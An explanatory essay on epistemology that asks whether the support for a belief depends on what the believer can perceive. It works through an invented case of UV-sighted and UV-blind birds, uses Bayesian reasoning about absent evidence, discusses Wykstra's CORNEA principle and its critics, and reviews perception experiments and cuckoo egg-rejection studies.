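# Does the evidence for a belief depend on what the believer can perceive and tell apart?

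## What is being asked

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, agree that how reasonable a belief is depends a lot on the believer's evidence. Believers get evidence through their senses and their ability to recognize things, which differ between species and between people. Philosophers disagree about how much these differences affect what each believer can reasonably believe, and some of the disagreement comes from treating several different claims as one. An invented case helps to distinguish these claims.

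Two birds nest in the same wood. Both normally lay cream eggs with brown speckles and a mark visible only in ultraviolet light. One bird can see ultraviolet (the UV-sighted bird) and the other cannot (the UV-blind bird). Each nest now contains an egg with the right colour and speckles but no ultraviolet mark. Each bird believes the egg is her own.

The mark is a *cue*, a feature of the world that indicates whether something is so, even if a given creature can't detect it. The UV-blind bird lacks a *discriminatory ability* that the UV-sighted bird has. Such an ability is a power to respond differently to things that differ, through the senses or trained recognition. It is fairly clear that the UV-sighted bird went wrong by forming her belief when she could see that the expected mark was missing. But the mark is missing from the UV-blind bird's egg too. Does that make her belief unsupported?

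Some philosophers deny that animals have beliefs, so for them the birds can only represent something else. The question also arises for people, since a blind person and a sighted person can stand in front of the same object and believe the same thing about it.

### Two readings of "unsupported"

Someone who calls the UV-blind bird's belief unsupported might mean that the missing mark is evidence against it, which is true in one sense of "evidence". Unmarked eggs are more often foreign than marked ones, so the blank shell bears on whose egg this is, just as fingerprints at a crime scene bear on who did it even if nobody has found them. But a detective who has not found the fingerprints is not unreasonable to leave them out of account. The UV-blind bird is worse placed than the detective, because the egg looks the same to her with or without the mark.

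The other possible meaning is that she needed the mark to support the belief in the first place, and without it her evidence is too weak. Whether that is true depends on what other evidence she has. She can see the speckles and that the egg is in her own nest. If foreign eggs are rare in nests, or if most of them have the wrong speckles, that may be enough. But if foreign eggs are as common in these nests as the birds' own, and their speckles always match, then the speckles and the location don't favour "mine" over "not mine", and her belief lacks support.

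These are different complaints, as we can see by swapping the unmarked egg for one of her own, which has the mark. If the problem was that the missing mark counted against her belief, the swap should fix it. If the problem was that she had too little evidence, the swap changes nothing, because she still cannot see the mark. In the wood full of perfect speckle copies, her belief about her own egg is as badly supported as her belief about a foreign one.

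### Three claims about abilities

The *relativity of possession* is the claim that a believer's abilities partly determine which evidence the believer has. The UV-sighted bird has the blankness of the shell as evidence and the UV-blind bird does not. The ability is not itself evidence. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidentialism*, someone's ability to pick out complex geometrical shapes by sight gives that person evidence that others lack, but the ability is not a state that carries information about anything. Lyons (2022), in *Cognitive diversity and the contingency of evidence*, supports roughly this way of limiting evidence. He argues that a believer's evidence must be limited to what the believer does or could base a belief on, since otherwise it would include everything that bears on justification, even laws of nature the believer has never heard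 of. The UV-blind bird could not base a belief on the blankness of the shell, so the blankness is not part of its evidence on this account.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to *have* evidence. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man heard fifteen years ago that a certain newscaster is unreliable. The memory is still stored, but he cannot now recall it. On the broadest account, he still has that evidence. On the narrowest, he has only what he is conscious of at the moment, and on accounts in between, he has what he could easily bring to mind by reflecting. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for the UV-blind bird, because even the broadest counts only what is somewhere in the believer's mind, and the missing mark never left a trace in hers.

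The *relativity of support* is the stronger claim that the same evidence can support a belief for one believer and not for another because their abilities differ. The original story cannot test this claim because the birds in it have different evidence. In a revised story, the end of the egg where the mark would be is buried in the nest lining, the rest of the shell looks the same to both birds, and they have the same memories and background beliefs. Neither bird now has any evidence about the mark. Does the evidence they do have support "this egg is mine" to the same degree for both? Someone who rejects the relativity of support says yes, whatever else the birds may be able to do. Someone who accepts it says the degree could differ if, for example, one bird were very good at judging from the speckles whether an egg is hers and the other were more or less guessing, even though neither bird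 treats her own skill as a reason for anything.

The *relativity of standards* is the claim that what counts as reasonable is set by what the believer, or its kind, can do. In the wood where foreign eggs are as common as the birds' own and copy the speckles perfectly, the UV-blind bird inspects her egg as carefully as her eyes allow and believes that it is hers. She meets the standard if it is to do the best one can with what one has, but probably not if it is the same for everyone. Her evidence is evenly balanced, and in such cases Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, recommend suspending judgment. Their example is the proposition that the number of ducks in existence is even. On their view, the bird's inability to improve her position would not turn an even chance into a good reason to believe the egg is hers.

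One can accept the relativity of possession and reject the other two. On this view, a bird's eyesight determines what evidence it has, but any given body of evidence supports the same conclusions for whoever has it, and the standard for reasonable belief is the same for everyone. This seems to give the right result in the original story. The UV-blind bird's belief is reasonable if speckles and location make it likely enough. The UV-sighted bird has the same speckles and location plus a blank where a mark should be, and that extra evidence alone may well make her belief unreasonable.

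So even if the UV-blind bird may reasonably believe something that the UV-sighted bird may not, that is no argument for the two stronger claims. Those claims need cases in which the evidence is the same or the standard is at issue. Lyons, who thinks that support varies with ability, concedes much of this. He says that when two people differ in how easily they can recall something, his opponents should reply that the two possess different evidence, and he allows that this reply might work quite well. He does not think it works for differences in the ability to draw inferences.

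### What "reasonable" does and does not mean

This report uses "justified" and "reasonable" interchangeably, for a belief that is proper given the believer's evidence. A justified belief can be false. Suppose a cuckoo laid the egg in the UV-blind bird's nest. Her belief is then false, but that doesn't mean she was wrong to hold it, given her evidence. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reaches the same conclusion from the fact that perception and memory justify beliefs even though they sometimes lead to error. A true belief can also be unjustified, as when someone makes a lucky guess.

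A justified belief can be true without being knowledge. Suppose the UV-blind bird looks at the cuckoo's egg and concludes that one of her own eggs is in the nest. One is, but it is hidden under the lining. Her belief is true and may be justified, but she does not know it, because the egg she is looking at has nothing to do with what makes her belief true. Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, and they led to the rebirth of the whole field, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*. They matter here because a believer who can't tell two things apart might lack knowledge but still be justified. Showing that the UV-blind bird does not know whose egg she is looking at is therefore not enough to show that her belief is unreasonable.

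Blamelessness is easier to confuse with justification. The UV-blind bird can't be blamed for failing to see the mark. But Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes, without evidence, that someone is spying on him, because he has a desire for attention that he cannot control. He is not to blame for the belief, but it is still unjustified. The forgotten report about the newscaster is a less extreme example. If the man's stored memory counts as evidence he has, his trust in the newscaster is unjustified, even though he cannot recall the memory and nobody could fault him for that. So we can't conclude that the UV-blind bird's belief is reasonable just because she couldn't have known better. She needs something that supports the belief, and the speckles may provide it.

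One can also have good grounds for a belief without believing on those grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, whose evidence justifies the belief that house prices will rise, although she has not yet thought it through or drawn any conclusion. She has what epistemologists call *propositional* justification, which means that it would be proper for her to believe the proposition. A belief has *doxastic* justification only if someone actually holds it and it rests on the right grounds. If the UV-blind bird would accept any egg-shaped object, and the speckles play no part in her accepting this one, she may have propositional justification but lack doxastic justification. This makes it hard to test claims about reasonable belief by watching animals, because they can behave the same way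 in either case.

A *defeater* removes or weakens the justification that a belief would otherwise have. Some defeaters are reasons to think the belief is false, as the blank shell is for the UV-sighted bird. Others are reasons to distrust one's grounds. If the UV-blind bird learned that the local cuckoos copy speckles exactly, she could no longer rely on the speckles, even though this would not show that the egg was a cuckoo's.

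Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that a believer does not have can defeat a belief. In a case from Feldman, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a professor believes that a film starts at eight because yesterday's newspaper said so. He is holding today's paper, which gives the time as half past seven, but he does not look at it. His wife says that he was not justified. Feldman holds that he was, and that whether he should have gathered more evidence is a separate question. Others agree with the wife and hold that evidence one *should* have had can defeat a belief. Even on their view, the UV-blind bird is in a better position than the professor, because he could have got the evidence he lacked by looking at the paper, while she could not get hers however long she looked at the egg.

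### Theories of justification

Most of the debate draws on two theories of justification. *Evidentialism*, which Feldman and Conee defended in a 1985 paper, is the view that an attitude to a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. *Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman, who gave reliabilism its classic statement, compares a man who glimpses a mountain goat from a great distance with one who gets a good look at it from 30 yards. Goldman says the second man's belief is more justified because beliefs formed from good looks at close range are more often true.

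The theories disagree about Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is one, or that anybody could be. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. According to a simple reliabilism, his belief is justified. Feldman and Conee say that it is not, because he has no reason for holding it. The theories disagree because Norman's ability produces his belief without giving him any evidence for it. For a reliabilist, what a believer can do bears directly on justification, since the process that produces the belief is the believer's ability in use. If the same evidence supports the same beliefs for everyone, an evidentialist can count abilities only through the evidence they provide.

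The last distinction is between internalism and externalism about justification. *Internalism* is the view that justification depends only on the believer's mind or, in another version, only on what the believer can find out by reflection. *Externalists* deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the dispute in terms of internal duplicates, two thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside. Internalists say the same beliefs are justified for both, however different their surroundings.

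Suppose the UV-blind bird lives in a wood among cuckoos whose eggs have perfect speckles, and she has a duplicate in a valley with no cuckoos. Neither bird knows how common cuckoos are. They have the same experiences, the same memories and the same way of recognising eggs, which usually gives the right answer in the valley and often fails in the wood. An internalist has to say that their beliefs are equally justified. A reliabilist, who is normally an externalist, can say that only the duplicate's belief is justified, provided that reliability depends on how well the process works where the bird uses it. Evidentialists are usually internalists but do not have to be, since some philosophers identify a person's evidence with what the person knows, and knowledge depends on the world as well as the mind. The two birds can perceive the same things, so if the UV-blind bird's belief is less justified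 than her duplicate's, the reason must be something other than what they can perceive.

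## When a missing cue counts against a belief

When the UV-sighted bird sees no mark on the egg, she should become less confident that it is hers, but the UV-blind bird should not, even though the egg in front of her is just as blank. Probability theory explains this difference and gives the size of the change in confidence, which matters for the many perceivers who can detect a cue only some of the time.

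### The rule

Two numbers describe how well a perceiver detects a cue. The *hit rate*, *h*, is how often the perceiver registers the cue when it is present, and the *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is how often the perceiver registers it when it is absent. The probability of missing a cue that is present is therefore 1 − *h*, and the probability of correctly registering nothing when the cue is absent is 1 − *f*.

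Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities after an observation, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. To get the new odds, one multiplies the old odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is that the cue is present, and the observation is that the perceiver did not detect it, then:

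new odds that the cue is present = old odds × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

The odds go down only if the fraction is less than 1, which requires *h* to be greater than *f*. So failing to detect a cue is evidence of its absence only if detection is more likely when the cue is present than when it is absent. If the two rates are equal, the odds don't change.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same reasoning against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If one is more likely to find tracks in the snow around a cabin when a bear has visited than when none has, then finding no tracks is evidence that no bear came. Stephens adds that one must consider everything one knows. If a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, snow without tracks is equally likely whether or not a bear came. One also has to look, because someone who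 stays indoors sees no tracks in either case. The UV-blind bird is in the same position as the person indoors, since she sees no mark whether or not it is there.

Her belief, though, is about whose egg it is, not about the mark. Suppose her own eggs carry the mark with probability *a* and foreign eggs with probability *b*, and that whether a bird registers a mark depends only on whether there is one. Then she registers a mark on her own eggs with probability *f* + *a*(*h* − *f*), and on foreign eggs with probability *f* + *b*(*h* − *f*). The difference is (*a* − *b*)(*h* − *f*). The first factor measures how well the mark separates her eggs from foreign ones, and the second measures how well she separates marked shells from unmarked ones. If either is zero, registering no mark has no bearing on whose egg it is. This means that a bird that can't see the mark learns nothing from failing to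 register it, even if all her own eggs carry it and no foreign eggs do.

### How far the belief should move

Suppose a bird's own eggs always carry the mark, foreign eggs never do, and nine in ten of the eggs in these nests are the owner's. Each bird starts out 0.9 confident that the egg is hers. The UV-sighted bird has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so when she registers no mark, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of about 0.32, and she should now think the egg is probably not hers.

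A third bird has weak ultraviolet vision, with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Her ratio is 0.4/0.6, so her odds only fall to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. She has some evidence against her belief, but should still hold it if 0.86 is enough for belief. The UV-blind bird's ratio is 1, so she stays at 0.9.

Psychologists often measure discriminatory ability with a quantity called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

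*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its mean, and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64, because 95% of the curve lies below the point 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the UV-sighted bird a *d′* of about 3.29 and the weak-sighted bird about 0.51. A perceiver whose two rates are equal has a *d′* of zero. The formula gives no value for a bird that never registers anything, since *z*(0) is infinite, but she has no sensitivity either. Both rates are needed because a bird that "registers" a mark on every egg has a hit rate of 1 but can't tell marked eggs from unmarked ones.

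*d′* alone does not determine how much a missing cue should count against a belief. A cautious bird that registers a mark only when it is very distinct might have a hit rate of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.004, which gives her almost the same *d′* as the UV-sighted bird. But she misses about a quarter of all marks, so when she registers nothing, her confidence should fall only to about 0.70. When she does register a mark, it is much stronger evidence than it would be for the UV-sighted bird.

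### Well calibrated and badly informed

The UV-blind bird gives every egg a probability of 0.9 of being hers, and 90% of them are. She is perfectly *calibrated*, which means that her probabilities match how often the things she assigns them to turn out true. The UV-sighted bird is perfectly calibrated too. She gives a probability of 0.32 to eggs on which she registers no mark, and 32% of them are hers. She gives a probability of over 0.99 to eggs on which she registers a mark, and over 99% of them are hers.

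The birds differ in how close their probabilities come to the truth about each egg. A common measure is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the bird's probability that an egg is its own and the truth, counted as 1 if the egg is its own and 0 if it isn't. The UV-blind bird has an error of 0.01 on nine eggs out of ten and 0.81 on the tenth, which averages 0.09.

| Bird | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after no detection | Probability after detection | Expected squared error |
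| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UV-sighted | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.036 |
| Weak-sighted | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.089 |
| UV-blind | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | (never happens) | 0.090 |

The weak-sighted bird does barely better than the UV-blind bird. The UV-sighted bird does better on average, but not with every egg. About one egg in 22 is her own and has a mark that she misses. Her confidence that the egg is hers then drops to 0.32, while the UV-blind bird's would have stayed at 0.9.

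So the UV-blind bird is badly informed, but I would not call her probability of 0.9 a mistake. If she can't tell the eggs apart, no other probability would give her a lower expected error. She still needs grounds for it, such as experience of how rare foreign eggs are.

### Fossils and fishing nets

Even for someone who has looked properly, a missing cue can be a very weak reason for doubt. Elliott Sober's main example, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), is fossils. If two species have a common ancestor, creatures intermediate between them must once have existed. If they don't, such creatures are less likely to have existed. If an expedition digs for fossils of an intermediate form and finds none, Sober accepts that this is evidence against common ancestry, as the rule above implies. But few animals turn into fossils and diggers find few of those, so the expedition would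 probably have found nothing either way. On Sober's view, as Strevens explains it in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), the motto should mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

A more thorough search makes finding nothing stronger evidence against common ancestry, but it doesn't change how strongly a find supports it. Suppose a particular intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 20% chance of existing if they don't. If the expedition had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate form that existed, a find is five times as likely on common ancestry as on separate ancestry (1% against 0.2%). Finding nothing is almost no evidence either way, because its probability is 99% on common ancestry and 99.8% on separate ancestry. If the expedition instead had a 90% chance of finding such a fossil, a find is still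 five times as likely on common ancestry (90% against 18%), but finding nothing is now about eight times as likely on separate ancestry (82% against 10%).

Sober's fishing net example, which goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, is the extreme case. Someone fishes in a lake and catches only large fish. With a fine net, that would be some evidence that the lake has no small fish. But if the mesh lets small fish slip through, the catch would contain only large fish whether or not the lake had small ones, so it is no evidence about small fish. The UV-blind bird is like someone fishing with the wide mesh.

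Strevens suggests another reading of the motto, on which absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. By "objective" he means, roughly, that scientists agree on the probabilities involved. They don't agree on how likely the expedition was to find nothing if the intermediate form existed, since that depends on where the animal lived, how its remains might have been preserved, and whether the diggers went to the right place. A find largely avoids this problem because the uncertainties cancel, as in the calculation above, assuming that a creature of this form would have been equally easy to find on either hypothesis. Strevens offers this reading as an account of what statisticians mean and does not defend it. He admits that it has a rather extreme consequence, which is that a fruitless search counts as scientific evidence against something's existence only if it covers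 everywhere the thing could be.

I think that consequence is too strong. People can disagree about the exact hit rate and still agree that it is high. Nobody knows precisely how likely a bear is to leave tracks in fresh snow, but if everyone puts it above 0.9, then a lack of tracks is decent evidence for everyone that no bear passed. An experimenter can often measure a perceiver's hit rate by showing her marked and unmarked eggs and counting how often she spots the mark. But Strevens's worry does apply to a perceiver who has no idea how often she misses the cue. She might know that seeing nothing should lower her confidence, but not by how much.

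### Wykstra's principle and its critics

The philosopher Stephen Wykstra proposed a principle about when we may take not seeing something as a sign that it isn't there. The principle came out of a debate about whether suffering is evidence against an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. William Rowe argued that we can see no good that would justify God in letting, for example, a fawn lie burned for days after a forest fire, so there probably is no such good. Wykstra replied that we shouldn't expect to see one even if it existed.

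Wykstra called his principle CORNEA, short for Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access. It applies when someone claims, based on a situation she is aware of, that "it appears that *p*". She is entitled to this claim only if she can reasonably believe that if *p* were false, the situation would probably differ in a way she could discern, "given her cognitive faculties and the use she has made of them".

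Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, illustrate it with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, inspects it carefully and sees no viruses. The doctor says that there appear to be none and goes to use the needle on a patient. The patient should object even to the claim that there *appear* to be no viruses, because the needle would look exactly the same if there were. Likewise, the UV-blind bird is not entitled to claim that there appears to be no mark on the egg. She may still have other grounds for a belief about the egg, just as the doctor might have had other grounds for thinking the needle clean if it had fallen on a sterile tray.

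CORNEA is stricter than the rule about hit rates because Wykstra and Perrine mean it as a condition on strong evidence only. What they call *levering* evidence should by itself take someone from suspending judgment, at a probability of about 0.5, to belief, at about 0.99. On their reading, an observation can be levering evidence for a hypothesis only if its probability is below 0.5 when the hypothesis is false. For a missing cue, the hit rate must therefore be above 0.5. A bird with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 fails the test, but registering nothing still gives her a little evidence, lowering the probability that the mark is there from 0.5 to 0.42. A bird that passes may still be far from having levering evidence. To go from 0.5 to 0.99 that there is no mark, she would need a hit rate of about 0.99.

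McBrayer (2009), in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence*, objects that CORNEA would leave us with no evidence for many ordinary beliefs. Merlussi and Miranda, in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, quote McBrayer's example of his son Patrick, who almost always naps from two to four. It is three o'clock, so McBrayer believes that Patrick is asleep. To see whether his evidence would be different if Patrick were awake, McBrayer considers the possible situation most like the actual one except that Patrick is awake, perhaps because of a spicy lunch. In that situation it is still three o'clock, Patrick still usually naps at this time, and everything looks the same to his father. CORNEA then implies that McBrayer has no evidence that Patrick is asleep, which is hard to believe.

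Wykstra and Perrine reply that McBrayer has misread the "if". He takes it as a counterfactual, which depends on the nearest possible situation in which Patrick is awake. They take it as a conditional probability, which averages over all the ways Patrick might be awake, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that before McBrayer knew his son's habits, he thought it equally likely that Patrick sleeps at three o'clock on 19 days in 20 and that he does so on 1 day in 20. Given only that Patrick is awake at three today, the probability that he is a regular napper is 5%. So McBrayer's actual evidence, that Patrick is a regular napper, is improbable given that Patrick is awake, and it passes the test easily.

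Their own example adapts a lottery case of McBrayer's. Holt has a ticket for a church raffle in which only one ticket was sold, and another for a raffle with a million tickets. His brother Klep, who steals but always confesses truthfully, takes one of them. Holt thinks it is 50/50 whether he still has a winning ticket. Then Klep confesses to taking the ticket for the church raffle, and Holt should be almost certain that he is left with a loser. In the nearest situation in which he holds a winner after all, his remaining ticket has simply been lucky and Klep's confession is the same, so on the counterfactual reading the confession fails CORNEA's test. But *given* that Holt holds a winning ticket, it is almost certainly the church one, and the probability that Klep would have confessed to stealing that ticket is only about one in a million. (Wykstra and Perrine get half that figure because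 they use the chances of the two ways of winning before it is given that Holt has won. It makes no difference to their argument.)

Merlussi and Miranda think the reply has a gap, because McBrayer's objection to the counterfactual would come back if the statement about probability implied the counterfactual. In a later paper Perrine argued that it doesn't. In Perrine's example, Moe draws one ball from an urn that contains a crimson, a scarlet, a cream and a blue ball. Given that he didn't draw the crimson ball, the probability that he drew a red one is only one in three. But it seems false that if he hadn't drawn the crimson ball, he wouldn't have drawn a red one, since he might have drawn the scarlet. Merlussi and Miranda answer that this depends on which theory of counterfactuals one accepts. On Robert Stalnaker's theory the counterfactual is neither true nor false, so the example doesn't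 show that a statement about probability can be true while the corresponding counterfactual is false.

This seems to me less of a problem for the probabilistic principle than for the debate about counterfactuals. When evidence should take someone from 0.5 to 0.99, Bayes's theorem implies that the evidence is improbable given that the hypothesis is false, and this holds on any theory of counterfactuals. If the counterfactual also followed, we would have to reject McBrayer's judgment about Patrick. Merlussi and Miranda suggest something close to this. They say that if the evidence for Patrick's nap is that strong, the nearest situation in which he is awake may be one with a different past, in which he never had the habit and his father knows it.

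### Perceivers who are wrong about what they can detect

The UV-sighted bird and the weak-sighted bird both registered no mark, yet I said that the first should lower its confidence to 0.32 and the second only to 0.86. This may not be a case of the relativity of support, because I calculated those figures from each bird's hit and false-alarm rates. If the birds know something about their own rates, they have different evidence. If they know nothing about them, it isn't obvious that they should arrive at those figures.

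Should a perceiver go by how detectable the cue really is, or by how detectable she has reason to think it is? Suppose the UV-blind bird is convinced that she sees ultraviolet as well as the UV-sighted bird does. She sees no mark on any egg, so she lowers her confidence that each egg is hers to 0.32, though nine in ten are hers. Her expected squared error is about 0.42, compared with 0.09 if she had known that she couldn't see the mark. The opposite mistake adds less error in this example. If the UV-sighted bird thought she was UV-blind and ignored what she saw, her error would rise from 0.036 to 0.09.

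The overconfident bird's low probability is inaccurate, but not necessarily unreasonable. Wykstra and Perrine distinguish CORNEA, which requires that it be *reasonable to believe* that the evidence would probably be different if the hypothesis were false, from CORE, which requires that this be *true*. An inference can satisfy CORNEA but fail CORE. For example, an eighteenth-century surgeon might never have heard of microbes and have good reason to think that any living thing on a lancet would be visible. He inspects the lancet, sees nothing alive on it and concludes that nothing is. His inspection is worthless as evidence about microbes, so it fails CORE. But he may well satisfy CORNEA, and his conclusion seems to me reasonable, though false.

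The same goes for the overconfident bird if she has good reason to trust her eyes. An evidentialist can say that her doubts about the egg fit her evidence, which includes misleading evidence about her vision. A reliabilist will probably disagree, because doubting an egg whenever she sees no mark gives her the wrong answer nine times in ten. If she trusts her eyes for no reason, neither theory supports her doubts, because a groundless belief about her eyesight can't make the lack of a visible mark evidence against the egg.

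Her overconfidence might not stay reasonable for long, either. If her vision were as good as she thinks, she would register a mark on 86% of eggs, and the probability of registering none on ten eggs would be about three in a billion. A bird that could keep track of this and consider the idea that she doesn't see ultraviolet would soon have overwhelming evidence that she doesn't. Blind people don't usually have to infer their blindness this way, because they know they lack a sense that others have.

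### Experiments on expected visibility

People take some account of how visible something would have been, though not everyone does. Mazor, Moran and Press (2025), in *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, tested this in three online experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants looked at a patch of flickering visual noise and decided whether it contained a faint letter (an A or an S, depending on the block), which it did on half the trials. Black pixels or bars hid varying amounts of the display, and participants were told to judge whether the letter was in the noise underneath.

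The trials with no letter are the useful ones, because the bars can't be hiding one. People who go only by what they see should falsely report a letter less often when the bars cover more, because they see less noise that could pass for a letter, whereas people who allow for the bars should make this mistake more often, because they expect to see little even when a letter is present.

In the first experiment, which hid either 5% or 15% of the pixels, false alarms hardly changed (17% and 18%). The other two experiments made the obstruction more obvious by covering either two or six whole rows with black bars. False alarms rose from 13% to 15% in the second experiment and by more, from 19% to 23%, in the third. Participants in the third experiment also saw two comparison patches behind the same bars and knew that both contained the letter, so they could see how much of a letter the bars would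 hide.

As one would expect, the bars also lowered the hit rate when the letter was present. In the third experiment, it fell from 85% to 75%. Calculated from the average rates, *d′* fell from about 1.9 to about 1.4.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 0.5 to 1. When they correctly said there was no letter, their average confidence was 0.87 with two rows hidden and 0.83 with six. From the average hit and false-alarm rates, I estimate that a "no letter" answer was right about 80% of the time with two rows hidden and 71% with six. So their confidence fell, as it should have, but perhaps not by enough. The comparison is rough, because the confidence ratings come from only half the blocks and I used only those for correct answers. But Mazor and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's answers and response times and reached a similar conclusion,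 that on the whole participants acted as if the bars hid the letter less than they really did.

The model has a single detector, which fires with probability 0.20 at each moment if the letter is there and 0.05 if it is not. Firing is therefore four times as likely with the letter as without it. Not firing is only about 1.2 times as likely without the letter as with it, so it takes many moments without firing to provide strong evidence of absence. This fits the finding that participants took several hundred milliseconds longer to report correctly that the letter was absent than that it was present. Bars that cut both firing probabilities to 60% of their values would leave firing four times as likely with the letter, but not firing would be only 1.1 times as likely without it. As with the fossils, finding nothing is weaker evidence of absence when the search is worse.

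The model also separates actual visibility from believed visibility, and the two explained different errors. When the bars covered more, the participants who missed many more letters tended to be those whose actual visibility fell a lot (correlations of 0.52 to 0.71). The increase in a participant's *false alarms* had almost nothing to do with actual visibility but was moderately correlated with believed visibility (0.31 to 0.39). So when no letter was present, what participants concluded depended more on how well they expected to be able to see a letter than on how well they actually could.

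People also differed a lot. On average, the bars made no difference to how long participants took to say correctly that there was no letter. But when Mazor and colleagues ran hundreds of trials with each of 20 participants, the bars had a significant effect on eight of them. Four took longer when the bars covered more, as one would expect of people who allow for the bars, and four were quicker. The quicker ones may have underestimated the bars or failed to use what they knew about them, and we can't tell which from the model. They may also have answered a different question, reporting whether they saw a letter when the instructions asked whether there was one.

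These results describe what people do, so they can't settle what it is reasonable to do. They also come from an unusually easy case, because the participants could see the bars and nearly everyone knows that bars make things behind them harder to see. In the case of the UV-blind bird, nothing covers the egg. The shell looks complete to her, with no dark patch to show where a mark might be.

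## Animals that cannot detect a cue

Many birds have to decide whether an egg is theirs. A female common cuckoo takes one egg from another bird's nest and lays her own in its place, usually within ten seconds. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes the other eggs out, and the nest's owners, called *hosts*, then feed it for about five weeks. Biologists have put many kinds of odd egg into nests to see which ones hosts throw out. These experiments show something about what hosts can detect, but it is harder to tell what they believe.

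### What hosts can tell apart

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reviews experiments in which hosts learned what their own eggs looked like and then rejected eggs that differed in background colour, spotting or size. The ability is therefore partly learned, and the great reed warblers that accept cuckoo eggs are mainly younger breeders.

Researchers usually don't know in advance which differences between eggs a host bird responds to. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* moved eggs between nests of the same species and considered eight traits of colour, brightness and pattern as possible predictors of rejection. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* gave foreign eggs to bramblings and chaffinches in 288 trials to find out how the chance of rejection depends on colour contrast. The position of a difference on the egg can also matter.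 Blackcaps and great reed warblers rely on the blunt end when they reject foreign eggs (Polacikova 2011), so burying that end in the nest lining could deprive them of evidence they use.

Ultraviolet light may be another cue. *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection* reports tests of Oriental reed warblers with blue model eggs and brown spotted ones. The paper classes the blue model as a poor imitation of the warblers' eggs but suggests that it may be the better match in the ultraviolet. If so, a person might think that a warbler that accepted the blue egg had missed an obvious difference, because the person cannot see the ultraviolet similarity. But a difference in ultraviolet need not matter to a host. Eggshells may reflect ultraviolet for other reasons, such as protecting the embryo from sunlight, which *Nest location and architecture as primary drivers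 of variation in UV reflectance* discusses.

A host's acceptance of a foreign egg also doesn't show that the host can't see a difference. The dunnock lays plain turquoise eggs but accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, densely spotted egg, and it would be surprising if it could not see that difference. *Discordancy or template based recognition* separates recognizing a foreign egg from deciding to reject it, and the dunnock might fail at either step. One could test whether a bird can see an ultraviolet mark by hiding food only under marked shells. If the bird learned to choose those shells, it could detect the mark, even if it accepted marked eggs in its nest.

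### Why reed warblers accept cuckoo eggs

A reed warbler might accept a cuckoo's egg because her evidence favours the belief that it is hers, or because she would lose too much by throwing out one of her own by mistake. Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated this loss in 1996, and Davies repeats the calculation in his review.

Davies and his colleagues assume a clutch of four eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, a warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four. If there is one, she loses them all, because the cuckoo chick ejects them. A warbler that tries to reject a *mimetic* cuckoo egg, one that resembles her own, picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and also ends up with nothing. The other 70% of the time she removes the right egg but breaks half an egg of her own on average, which leaves her with 2.5. She therefore keeps 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs on average. Davies and his colleagues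 assume that she also makes a mistake 30% of the time when there is no cuckoo egg, and that she loses an average of 1.2 eggs with each mistake.

| What the warbler does | Eggs left if there is no cuckoo egg | Eggs left if there is a cuckoo egg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If a proportion *q* of nests contain a cuckoo egg, accepting is better when

4(1 − *q*) > 3.6(1 − *q*) + 1.75*q*

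This is true as long as *q* is below about 19%. (The 3.6 is rounded from 3.64, which gives 17%.) The 1996 paper gave a range of 19% to 41%. Across Britain, cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests. At the fenland sites that Davies studied, the figure was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The warblers accepted 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, which is roughly the best policy according to the calculation.

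But we can't tell from this why they accept, because both explanations predict acceptance when only 6% of nests contain a cuckoo egg. If that egg is one of four in the nest, only 1.5% of all the eggs are foreign. Even a warbler that could not tell the eggs apart would have excellent reason to believe that a given egg was hers, if she had some indication of how rare foreign eggs are.

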